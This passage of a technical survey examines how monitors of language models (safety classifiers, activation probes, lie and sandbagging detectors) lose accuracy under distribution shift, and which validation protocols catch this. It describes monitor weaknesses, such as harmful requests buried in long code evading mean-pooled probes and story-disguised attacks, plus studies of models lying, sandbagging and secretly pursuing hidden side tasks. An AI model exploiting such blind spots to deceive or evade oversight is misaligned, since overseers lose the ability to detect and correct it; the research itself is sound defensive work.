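Xiao also found a simpler error in the filter's published results. The code estimated the error rates at a threshold for all 21 configurations by interpolating between neighbouring points of the ROC curve, instead of applying the threshold and counting the errors. One configuration had a reported false positive rate of 50.0%, but direct counting gave 1.5%.

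### Recalibrating on new traffic

The usual remedy is to recompute the threshold from benign examples of the new traffic. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) compared this with reusing the old threshold, in monitors for models that process images and text. The target false positive rate was 5%, but the old thresholds produced rates as high as 79% and missed the required standard in 9 of 16 configurations for one model and 11 of 16 for another. Recalibrated thresholds met it every time. However, the developer has to know that the new examples are benign, and the result covers only traffic already collected.

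A few labelled examples can also help correct the scores themselves. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built detectors that learn only from safe text and flag anything unusual. These had false positive rates between 12% and 92% on two new kinds of benign text. They then used 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new benign data to adjust the scores separately for each cluster of similar texts, which reduced the false positive rate to at most 4.1%. This adjustment required examples of both the new benign text and the harmful behaviour, so it could not have been made before the new text appeared.

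### Detecting a shift without labels

Ideally, operators would detect a shift and correct the threshold automatically, without waiting for labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested both steps on four text safety classifiers. The detector used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores and that of an earlier reference set. In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 prompts on average. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were benign, which probably made the change easier to detect than a gradual drift in ordinary traffic.

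After an alarm, Leong tried to recalibrate by giving more weight to the calibration examples that most resembled the new traffic. In theory, each example x should get the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_cal(x)

Each calibration example's weight is how much more common such an example is in the new traffic than in the calibration data. If the weights are accurate and the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed, weighting the scores restores the conformal guarantee. Leong estimated the weights by training a second classifier to tell old examples from new ones by their internal representations.

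Leong measured coverage, the share of examples whose true label was in the conformal method's set of plausible labels. The target was 90%. These are the results for new prompts that paraphrased harmful requests.

| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
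| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Reweighting failed for three of the four classifiers because the second classifier separated old and new examples perfectly. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred examples, it could do so even if the two groups overlapped. It then gave every calibration example the minimum weight, as if none of them resembled the new traffic. Because the weights were equal, the procedure left the calibration scores almost unchanged, and it gave no error message.

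When the new prompts were publicly collected jailbreaks, reducing the representations to 32 principal components raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this on the other kinds of shift. The reduction also left Llama Guard's 300 calibration examples with an effective sample size of about 20, because a few examples received most of the weight. That may be enough for a 10% error rate, but a conformal threshold for a 1% error rate needs at least 99 examples.

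The experiment was a severe test of recalibration because every calibration example was benign and every new example was harmful. The labels changed along with the wording, and weights that depend only on the inputs are not designed to correct for a change in labels. The coverage figures therefore do not show how well reweighting would work if only benign traffic changed. The collapse of the weights does not depend on the labels, so it could happen in that case too.

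The shift detector also needs an alarm threshold, which Leong estimated from only 50 streams of unshifted prompts. The detector's false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across the four classifiers. In a separate test with DeBERTa, mixing ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and longer conversations raised the rate from 4.3% to 23.4%, although all the prompts were benign. Recalibrating the detector on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

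## How far performance falls when the data change

The drop in performance on new data is easiest to measure when the developer has fixed every choice before seeing that data. A developer who uses the new data to pick the layer or threshold will measure a smaller drop than the monitor would show in deployment. Changing only one aspect of the data at a time also makes the measurement clearer, because a probe may work on a new topic and still fail on longer prompts, an unusual writing style, or text from a different source.

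### Longer prompts

The Gemini study isolates the effect of prompt length fairly well. Kramár and colleagues fixed the layer in advance and chose each probe's seed and threshold on validation data that contained no long prompts. They then tested the probes on long benign prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which they made by adding public code to short programming questions from the test set. They made long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request before, after or in the middle of the code.

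| Probe design | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Attention within short windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

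The five probes had broadly similar error rates on short prompts, but on long ones the mean-pooled linear probe missed nearly every attack, while the 20-head MultiMax probe caught every attack but flagged 82% of benign prompts. The MultiMax probe adds up the highest token scores from 20 sets of weights. The miss rates of the first four probes are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, which is far too many for chance to explain such differences.

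The same rule set the threshold for both probes, by minimising a weighted error on short prompts. They failed in opposite directions because length affects a mean and a maximum differently. Suppose the threshold is 0, the tokens of a 1,000-token harmful request score 4 on average, and tokens of ordinary code score −1. The request alone has a mean score of 4. With 899,000 tokens of code around it, the mean is

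(1,000 × 4 − 899,000 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.99

so the probe raises no alarm, although the harmful tokens score just as high as before.

With max pooling, every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If benign token scores were independent and normally distributed, and the threshold were four standard deviations above their mean, about 1.6% of benign 500-token prompts would contain at least one token above the threshold. A benign 900,000-token prompt would contain about 28 such tokens on average, so it would almost certainly trigger an alarm. Real token scores are correlated, which may be why the actual false-alarm rate was 82% rather than 100%.

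More short prompts in the validation set would not have revealed either problem, and might have led a developer to choose the wrong probe. If we apply the validation weights to the errors on short test prompts, the attention probe has a loss of 0.012 and the windowed design 0.014. A developer who saw only these results would have slightly preferred the attention probe, even though it misses 88% of long attacks.

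Kramár and colleagues fixed the problem in two ways. First, they trained a windowed probe only on short prompts, and it missed just 3% of long attacks. They designed it after seeing other probes fail on long prompts, so its result, unlike those in the first two rows, doesn't test a choice fixed in advance. Second, they trained the attention probe on long prompts, which worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

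The linear probe missed 70% of attacks rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, while the attention probe missed only 2.4%. When Kramár and colleagues disguised attacks as stories, the attention probe missed 43%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34% when prompted to classify the same requests. Part of the probe's drop in performance on that dataset therefore comes from attacks that are hard to recognise in general.

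### New kinds of lie

Early results suggested that deception probes transferred well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probes only on simple instructed lies and role-play, and did not tune the layer or threshold to more realistic scenarios, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately failing safety evaluations. The probes still achieved AUROCs above 0.95 on those scenarios, but the researchers considered them insufficient as a robust defence.

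Later studies tried more kinds of lie and found larger drops. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) introduced Liars' Bench, a benchmark covering several types of lie, and found that existing detectors did not generalise across them. One possible reason was that developers had trained the detectors on text the model had not written. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this explanation by collecting lies that models produced themselves in 12 settings, including factual lies under pressure, false denials of ability, and agreement with a user's mistaken opinion.

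Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, rather than training probes on activations. They trained on half the types of lie, tested on the other half, and used validation loss to decide when to stop training. On the types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it was only between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples, and training on a wider mix of datasets did not improve transfer.

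A detector trained on one form of claimed inability also worked on a second form, deliberately playing chess badly, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. Wrong labels could also account for some of the drop in performance. About a quarter of the labels changed when a stronger language model reviewed them, and the tested model may have been confused or playing a part in some of the cases counted as lies.

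EleutherAI, a research group, saw similar failures with activation probes during a lie-detection contest in July 2026. Its researchers trained more than ten linear probes, mostly on the organisers' development data. Probes that did well on that data often fell to chance on the leaderboard's hidden data, and some ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. After the contest, the researchers tested five of the probes, unchanged, on a wide range of other datasets. Each did significantly worse than chance on at least one dataset, ranking honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

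The contest's own baselines show that success on one dataset can be a poor predictor of success on another. The leaderboard used two hidden validation datasets, Iris and Notus. These are the AUROCs for one of the monitored models, Qwen 3.5.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Probe using mean activations | 0.950 | 0.617 |
| Probe on the answer to a follow-up question | 0.989 | 0.480 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.854 | 0.495 |
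| Language model reading only the text | 0.964 | 0.526 |

Notus was also difficult for the text-only baseline, so the probes' losses are not specific to activation monitoring. EleutherAI's best text-only method reached an AUROC of 0.872 on the same data, which shows that the lies were detectable. The group tried about 290 detectors and submitted many of them to the leaderboard, so selection probably inflated its final scores somewhat. EleutherAI described its results before the organisers had released scores on the private test data.

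### A different writing style

A change in writing style can make a deception probe fail even when the kind of deception stays the same. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, using prompts that told the model to answer factual questions honestly or falsely. It chose the best layer and penalty using data in the original, neutral style, on which every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. It then tested the probes on eight other styles, including slang, pirate talk, formal academic prose and sarcasm.

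*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that the average AUROC over the eight styles fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The larger model's probe had scored higher on neutral text, so the validation score did not predict that its AUROC would fall further.

The activations still contained the information needed to detect deception. When the study added four of the styles to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four, which the probes had not seen, was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one. This shows that varied training can make a probe robust to changes in style, but it doesn't show that the probe can detect new kinds of deception, because the questions and the way of inducing lies were familiar from training. In the study, probes transferred poorly between different kinds of deception, and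 choosing a better layer did not solve the problem.

### Personas and obedience

von Klinski and colleagues tested whether lie detectors respond to falsehood itself or to something that usually accompanies it. They wrote system prompts for 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal citizen of George Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered about 100 questions per character, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, which produced 8,916 answers.

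In the first of two tests, they placed each of these answers after the character prompt that had produced it, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt without detecting falsehood. In the second, they placed true and false answers after the same prompt, so the prompt no longer showed which answers were false.

Another test checked whether a probe detects falsehood or disobedience. The model had to solve a simple problem, such as 7 + 6, and put the answer in square brackets. One answer was true but in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the other was false but in the right brackets, "[11]". A probe that detects falsehood should rank "(13)" as more truthful, while a probe that detects disobedience will rank "[11]" as more truthful.

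The table gives the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. Six of the rows show probes from earlier work, labelled by their training data.

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | All answers after the character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
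| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The study's own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All six earlier probes had AUROCs near 0.9 in the first test and below 0.5 in the last. The probe with an AUROC of 0.032 rated the obedient false answer as more truthful in about 97% of comparisons, although it had the largest training set, with 129,776 responses. In those data, the truthful answer agrees with the system prompt and the lie contradicts it, so the probe could succeed by detecting conflict with the prompt. More examples of the same kind would not have corrected this.

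von Klinski and colleagues chose the layers without using any of the new data, and the AUROCs do not depend on a threshold.

The study's own probe differed mainly in its training examples. Von Klinski and colleagues trained it on simple true and false statements, plus questions that the model was instructed to answer wrongly. The obedient answer to these questions was false, so obedience no longer predicted truth. They designed the training data to remove that correlation, so the perfect score on the last test is unsurprising. The 0.976 on character prompts is better evidence, although they developed the probe with that problem in mind too.

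Unknown shortcuts probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the study's tests for specific shortcuts, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when all answers followed the character prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by comparison with what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because false statements can mislead a user whatever the model's reason for making them. Someone could object that an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying, so a lie detector has no reason to flag what the character says. A developer who cares only about deliberate deception may give the character results less weight, but the arithmetic test does not depend on how one interprets role-play.

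### Who wrote the text

A detector can also learn to recognise which model wrote a text. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) studied sandbagging detectors that read embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. The detector caught 89% of deceptive answers when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but only 2% (95% confidence interval 0% to 8%) when honest and deceptive text came from the same model. It could also distinguish one model's honest answers from another's, which confirmed that it was detecting the model that wrote the text.

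Activation monitors can have the same problem, although these detectors did not read the monitored model's activations. Developers often take harmful examples from one collection and benign examples from another. The collections may differ in author, length, formatting and topic, and a probe can use any of these differences to separate harmful from benign.

### Why validation data reward a shortcut

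In all these cases, the training data contain a shortcut, a property that predicts the label in those data but not everywhere. Validation data from the same source will contain the shortcut too. A configuration that uses the shortcut will then score higher than one that doesn't, so the developer will select that configuration.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two layers for a probe. On layer A, the probe detects harm with an AUROC of 0.90 on any data. On layer B, it detects a formatting quirk that almost always accompanies harmful examples in the training and validation data, so its AUROC on those data is 0.99. In deployment, the quirk is more common in benign prompts than in harmful ones, and layer B's AUROC falls to 0.01.

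If errors are independent, a developer with ten harmful and ten benign validation examples would choose layer A by chance about one time in eight. With 100 of each, the developer would almost never choose it, so more validation data make the developer less likely to pick the better layer. Layer B's validation score is accurate, so its selection optimism is close to zero, but its shift loss is 0.98 and the selection regret is 0.89.

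In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this effect in probes that detect malicious prompts. The benchmark contained 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a probe could label those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

Fomin trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, then repeatedly held out one whole dataset and tested the probe on it.

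| Evaluation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| New examples from the same datasets | 0.997 |
| Datasets absent from training | 0.912 |

The first two rows agree, so there is no sign of selection optimism. This is expected, because Fomin used the model's final layer and a standard penalty without tuning either. The whole loss of 0.085 appears when the datasets change, and a conventional test set would have missed it. A small part of this loss may arise because the last figure pools scores from a different probe for each omitted dataset, and those scores may not be on the same scale.

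Across four models, AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on unseen datasets than in cross-validation. Single-class datasets do not explain the whole gap, because accuracy on five datasets with both malicious and benign prompts was still 12.5 points lower when the tested dataset was left out of training.

Fomin also looked for individual features that served as shortcuts. For each sparse-autoencoder feature j, the study compared its weight in the full probe, wⱼ, with its weight after leaving out dataset i:

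rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

A value near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, while a value near or below zero means its weight vanishes or changes sign when one particular dataset is left out. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the model. The measure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because correlated features can exchange weight whenever a probe is retrained, and taking the minimum over many datasets picks out the most extreme change.

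Choosing a different layer made little difference on average. Accuracy on unseen datasets was 82.3% for layer 27 and 81.8% for layer 31. The token that the probe read mattered a great deal for individual datasets, but the better position differed between datasets. On one dataset, accuracy was 65% at the last token before the model's reply and 43% at the last token of the user's message. On another, the figures were 29% and 71%, so a developer who selected the token position on one of these datasets would have chosen the worse position for the other.

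Removing a known shortcut is also difficult. Fomin tried reweighting the examples, training the probe to ignore the dataset's identity, and deleting the directions that encoded it, but none of these closed the gap. The directions that identified the dataset partly overlapped with those that identified malicious prompts, so deleting them also removed some of the information about whether a prompt was malicious.

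The same thing happened to a whole list of candidates in a text-classification contest. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026), the task was to decide whether an AI's written reasoning was safe. The training texts were 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and in one language, while the test texts averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. Condrey trained or designed four classifiers without using test labels and scored them by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes.

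| Classifier | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Rule that looks for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

The classifier with the best validation score scored 0.386 lower on the test. Condrey describes its test score as the lowest and the relation between validation and test scores as inverse, but the table doesn't support either claim. The two classifiers that did best on validation data also did best on the test, in reverse order. The one with the best validation score was only 0.052 below the best of the four on the test. Nearly all of the 0.386 drop was common to every candidate, so a better selection rule could not have avoided it.

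In the contest's other task, telling human solutions from AI ones, Condrey traced part of the drop in performance to specific features. One feature detected the phrase "Final Answer", which appeared in 93.6% of the relevant training examples and none of the test examples. After Condrey replaced such features with measures of vocabulary, the validation score rose by 0.172 and the test score by 0.009, so validation alone overstated the improvement by a factor of about 19.

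### Where detection held up

Some probes transfer well, and the most impressive recent example used far more varied training data than earlier work. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, including ordinary chats, deception games and misreported tool results. They balanced honest and dishonest examples and controlled for length and number of messages, so that these could not serve as shortcuts. Their probes read six layers across the middle and later parts of the model, which avoided having to pick one.

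The probes were tested on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second, harmful task in two environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, neither of which was used for the training transcripts. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena. The strongest language-model monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976.

The method asks the agent a question after each action and reads the activations at its answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three questions and chose a different one for each environment. In BashArena, they needed the most specific question, whether the agent had worked towards a hidden side task, because the vaguer ones caused false alarms in long runs. An operator who did not know what kind of misbehaviour to expect might have chosen a less suitable question.

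The probes also detected lies that nobody could identify from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold set on familiar data, it caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%. Because the lies and truths came from different models, the probe may have responded to some other difference between them in this test. In a second test, a probe distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997, which is harder to explain that way. Earlier probes had done poorly in this setting. Mismatched activations don't explain their poor performance, because *Did you lie?* (2026) had trained its detectors separately for each fine-tuned model.

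More training data improved detection in SHADE-Arena. Hollinsworth and colleagues always drew equal numbers of examples from all 28 families, so this experiment shows the benefit of enlarging an already varied collection, but not how much of the improvement came from variety. Hopkins and colleagues found no benefit from combining datasets, but they had fewer types of lie and trained models to report their own lies instead of training probes on activations. Together, the two results don't settle how much variety is enough.

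Probes can also transfer without a huge training set when the new cases resemble the old ones. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used 750 examples per model to detect mistakes in tool calls, such as a missing parameter or a wrong value. They trained probes on some types of mistake and tested them on others. Many of the probes had AUROCs above 0.75 on the unseen types, compared with above 0.80 for most models when the training and test mistakes were of the same types. Probes transferred better in larger models. Yeats and colleagues reported results for every fifth layer instead of selecting the best one, so selection did not inflate these figures. However, the shift was mild, because the training and test examples came from the same benchmark and had the same format.

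### Shift loss and selection optimism compared

Most of the measured losses from changes in the data are much larger than the optimism from choosing a layer. Acharya and colleagues' layer sweeps inflated accuracy by at most 0.019, and even the hypothetical sweep over 80 layers with independent errors had an average optimism of 0.055. By comparison, AUROC fell by 0.085 for Fomin's probe when the dataset changed, by 0.20 to 0.25 for Hopkins and colleagues' detectors on new kinds of lie, and by about 0.51 for the larger Gemma probe on new styles.

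The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. von Klinski and colleagues built their tests to expose particular weaknesses, and a probe that falls to 0.03 there may do much better on ordinary traffic. Researchers are also more likely to write about a dramatic failure than about a probe that loses two points. Selection optimism can also be much larger than 0.019 when the validation set is tiny. Varma and Simon found an average bias of 12 percentage points with 40 samples of pure noise. With a few dozen examples and a flexible search, the loss from selection could be about as large as the loss from changed data.

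Most of these studies report AUROC, which leaves out any further damage from a threshold that no longer fits, so their figures understate what an operator would lose. A threshold chosen to meet a false-alarm budget often fails to meet it on new data, even when the monitor still ranks examples well. Updating the monitored model can also make the threshold unsuitable, even if the prompts stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept probes fixed through such updates and found that checking how well they still ranked prompts missed most of the damaging updates. Estimating the false positive rate at the deployed threshold on trusted benign prompts caught most of them.

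## Evaluation protocols and what each one guards against

Selection optimism and shift loss need different checks, because a protocol can eliminate one without reducing the other. A good result therefore means little unless the reader knows which data influenced which choice.

### A test set used once

The simplest protocol is to hold out some labelled examples, make every choice without them, and score the finished monitor on them once. Choosing among configurations then doesn't bias the score upward, however many the developer tried. The score applies only to data like the test set, and its precision depends on how many examples the developer can hold out. With 120 test examples, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points.

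A held-out test set stops protecting against overfitting as soon as a test result influences a later decision. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Model validation in machine learning*. Fifty pipelines each have a true accuracy of 86%, and the developer scores all of them on the same 200 test examples. If their errors are independent, the best pipeline will score 91.2% on average, but it will still average 86% on fresh examples.

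A developer can slow this erosion by using a program that returns only one bit per trial. Baygin and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, under which the developer decides in advance when to open the test set and collects a new one if the result leads to any change in the monitor.

### Nested cross-validation

When labelled examples are too scarce to lock away, nested cross-validation lets every example serve as test data once without influencing the choices behind its own score. It has four steps:

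1. Divide the data into outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the remaining data, run an ordinary cross-validation for every candidate configuration and pick the winner.
3. Retrain the winner on all the remaining data and score it once on the outer fold.
4. Repeat this for each outer fold and combine the scores.

Every operation that learns from data belongs inside the outer loop, including scaling the activations, ranking the features, and choosing the layer, penalty, pooling rule and threshold. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) describes software for small scientific datasets that reruns even stability selection within each outer fold, before the inner search. In the study of code correctness, Di Cicco chose the layer and the penalty in the inner loop.

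The number of probes to train is

outer folds × (inner folds × configurations + 1)

Ten outer folds, five inner folds and 1,600 configurations require training 80,010 probes. This is practical for linear probes because the developer computes the activations only once. Using three inner folds instead of five reduces the work by 40% but makes the comparison between candidates noisier. For a monitor that is itself a fine-tuned language model, nesting usually takes too much compute.

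Nested cross-validation scores a selection procedure, and each outer fold may select a different layer. To get a monitor to deploy, the developer reruns the selection on all the data and trains one with the selected settings. The outer scores are the performance estimate for that monitor, although none of them comes from testing it. The scores can also be noisy. Barnard cites Vabalas and colleagues, who found that ordinary cross-validation inflated accuracy most with samples in the low hundreds, and that nesting removed the inflation but increased the variance.

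Like a single test set, nested cross-validation says nothing about data unlike the developer's own.

### Choosing well and reporting honestly

Wainer and Cawley object that nested cross-validation is excessive for most practical purposes. In their comparison of 12 algorithms, choosing by "flat" cross-validation, which reuses the tuning scores, reduced accuracy only slightly. The reduction was generally smaller than the error in the nested estimates themselves, measured as the difference between estimated accuracy and accuracy on held-out data, so they considered it irrelevant in practice.

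Wainer and Cawley argue convincingly that flat cross-validation is enough for choosing an algorithm. Nesting doesn't change the deployed classifier's settings, because the developer finds those by flat cross-validation on all the data either way. But Wainer and Cawley also point out that the selected classifier's flat cross-validation score is too high. A developer can therefore choose a layer by flat cross-validation and still need a nested estimate, or an untouched test set, for the published figure.

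The error in the flat score depends on the search. In Acharya and colleagues' sweeps over 12 layers, the score was too high by at most 0.019, which would rarely change a decision. In Ambroise and McLachlan's experiment with shuffled labels, selecting genes outside the cross-validation made useless classifiers look almost perfect. Wainer and Cawley limit their conclusion to algorithms with few settings, so it doesn't cover a search over thousands of neurons or probe designs.

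According to Baygin and colleagues, nesting adds little when the developer fixed the whole pipeline before looking at the data, or when the developer has a large test set and uses it only once.

### Splitting by group

Both protocols assume that held-out examples are unrelated to training examples. When examples are grouped by pair, template or scenario, the developer has to keep each group on one side of the split.

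Related examples usually make the score too high when they fall on both sides of the split. In another invented example from Baygin and colleagues, a classifier diagnoses 30 people from 20 short brain recordings each. Its accuracy is 71% when each person's recordings stay on one side of the split, but 97% when they can fall on both sides, because the classifier has partly learned to recognise people.

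Leakage can also make the score too low, as Yen found when training probes to detect conflicts between a passage and a model's own knowledge. Each question came in two versions, one with a conflict and one without. A random split by row often put one version in the training set and its near-copy, with the opposite label, in the test set, so a probe that had memorised the first would mislabel the second. On layer 8, held-out accuracy was 0.244, far below chance. When Yen kept both versions on the same side of the split, accuracy was 0.56, which showed that the probe had learned almost nothing. An accuracy far below 50% on balanced data is a good reason to look for split pairs.

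In nested cross-validation, the inner folds need the same grouping as the outer ones. If only the outer folds keep scenarios together, the inner loop will favour configurations that recognise familiar scenarios. The developer will end up with a worse monitor than they could have chosen, which is selection regret, but the outer score will still be free of selection optimism.

Splitting data by group prevents leakage only through the relationship that defines the groups. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* kept each honest example and its deceptive partner in the same fold. On new pairs of the same kind, three of its five deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000. The best probe reached 0.992 on a small dataset built in a similar way, but no probe did better than 0.706 on role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie. Cross-validation grouped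 by pair could not have revealed that drop, because every fold contained the same type of deception.

Groups also limit how much the data can show. For N examples in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between examples in the same group, the effective sample size is roughly

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 600 examples in 12 groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.2, it is only 56.

Confidence intervals can be too narrow when they treat related results as independent. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* trained probes on one model and used them on another, for all 30 ordered pairs of six models. On questions about common misconceptions, difference-of-means probes had an AUROC 0.038 higher than logistic regression. Resampling pairs of models gave a 95% interval of 0.020 to 0.041 for this difference, but the pairs are not independent because they share models. Resampling the source and target models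 instead gave an interval of −0.025 to 0.074, so the advantage was no longer clear.

### Shuffled labels

A permutation test shows what score a pipeline would get if there were nothing to find. The developer shuffles the labels, reruns the whole procedure including every selection step, and records the score. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

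If selection leaks information, runs with shuffled labels will also score well above chance. The test therefore exposes errors such as selecting neurons before cross-validating, but only if the developer shuffles the labels before selecting the neurons.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) combined this test with nested cross-validation to study whether activations in Llama-3.3-70B reveal, before the model has written anything, whether it will answer a request or ask for clarification. The dataset had only 100 requests, 42 of which led to a clarifying question, and 8,192 activations for each, so a probe could easily have fitted the training examples perfectly by chance.

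Jalal-Kamali trained a probe on every fourth layer, chose each probe's regularization penalty in an inner loop, and scored it on outer folds. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 on the first layer and between 0.83 and its peak of 0.866 from layer 36 onward. Jalal-Kamali also reran the procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. From layer 16 onward, the probes trained on the real labels beat every shuffled run, which gives a p-value of about 0.005.

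The inner loop did not choose the layer, so the peak is still the best of 20 scores. Picking the highest-scoring layer can have added only a few points, because the later layers all performed about equally well.

Shuffling the labels also breaks any link between them and a shortcut, so a permutation test can't show whether the probe relies on one. Jalal-Kamali checked for this by training a probe on a much smaller model, which had not written any of the responses. That probe still reached an accuracy of 0.72, probably because some requests were visibly ambiguous. The probe on the larger model scored about 0.14 higher, and part of that gap could come from picking up the same ambiguity in more detail.

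Di Cicco tested a suspected shortcut, prompt length, more directly. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.657 for predicting whether the model's code would work. Removing the linear effect of length from every activation lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842, so length explained only a small part of its performance. A check like this works only for shortcuts the developer has thought of.

### Random directions

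A random-direction baseline replaces the trained probe's weights with random ones and scores them on the same examples. It shows how well a probe could do without learning anything about the task.

Yen's results show why testing random directions differs from shuffling labels. Yen shuffled the claims' labels 2,000 times, and the best layer under the true labels beat the best layer in every shuffle (p = 0.0005). A chance match between scores and labels is therefore very unlikely. Yet on most layers, many random directions separated the claims as well as the trained probe did. Yen suggests this is because the groups differ strongly along a few directions. Shuffling the labels would remove that difference, while testing random directions on the true labels keeps it.

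A developer who wants to say that the probe detects conflict needs it to beat random directions, though one who only wants a detector for those exact claims may not care why it works. The random-direction baseline is easy to run because it requires no training.

Random directions are also a useful control when testing whether a direction influences behaviour. When Jalal-Kamali removed the probed difference from the model's activations, clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23.

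### Correcting for many layers

If a developer tests 21 layers at the 5% level and none of them contains a signal, an average of about one will pass by chance. To correct for this with Holm's method, the developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by 21, the second by 20 and so on, and raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. Accepting only corrected values under 0.05 keeps the probability of any false positive to at most 5%.

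Yen applied this correction to comparisons with 2,000 random directions. In one version, the directions were equally likely to point anywhere. In another, they tended to follow the directions along which the claims' activations varied most.

| Layer and comparison | Random directions | p-value | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, contradicting vs faithful claims | Anywhere | 0.046 | 0.93 |
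| 28, contradicting vs faithful claims | Anywhere | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 28, original vs altered year | Anywhere | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 28, contradicting vs faithful claims | Following the claims | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| 28, original vs altered year | Following the claims | 0.007 | 0.15 |

Layer 18 would have counted as a discovery without the correction. Whether layer 28 counts as one depends on how the developer defines a random direction, so developers should choose the definition before running the test.

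Correcting for the number of layers tested also requires enough random shuffles. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201. Jalal-Kamali tested 20 layers and describes no correction across them. Holm's method would have raised even the smallest p-value to about 0.10, and getting it below 0.05 would have required at least 400 shuffles. The finding is still not in serious doubt, since a balanced accuracy of 0.866 on 100 requests is about seven standard errors above chance.

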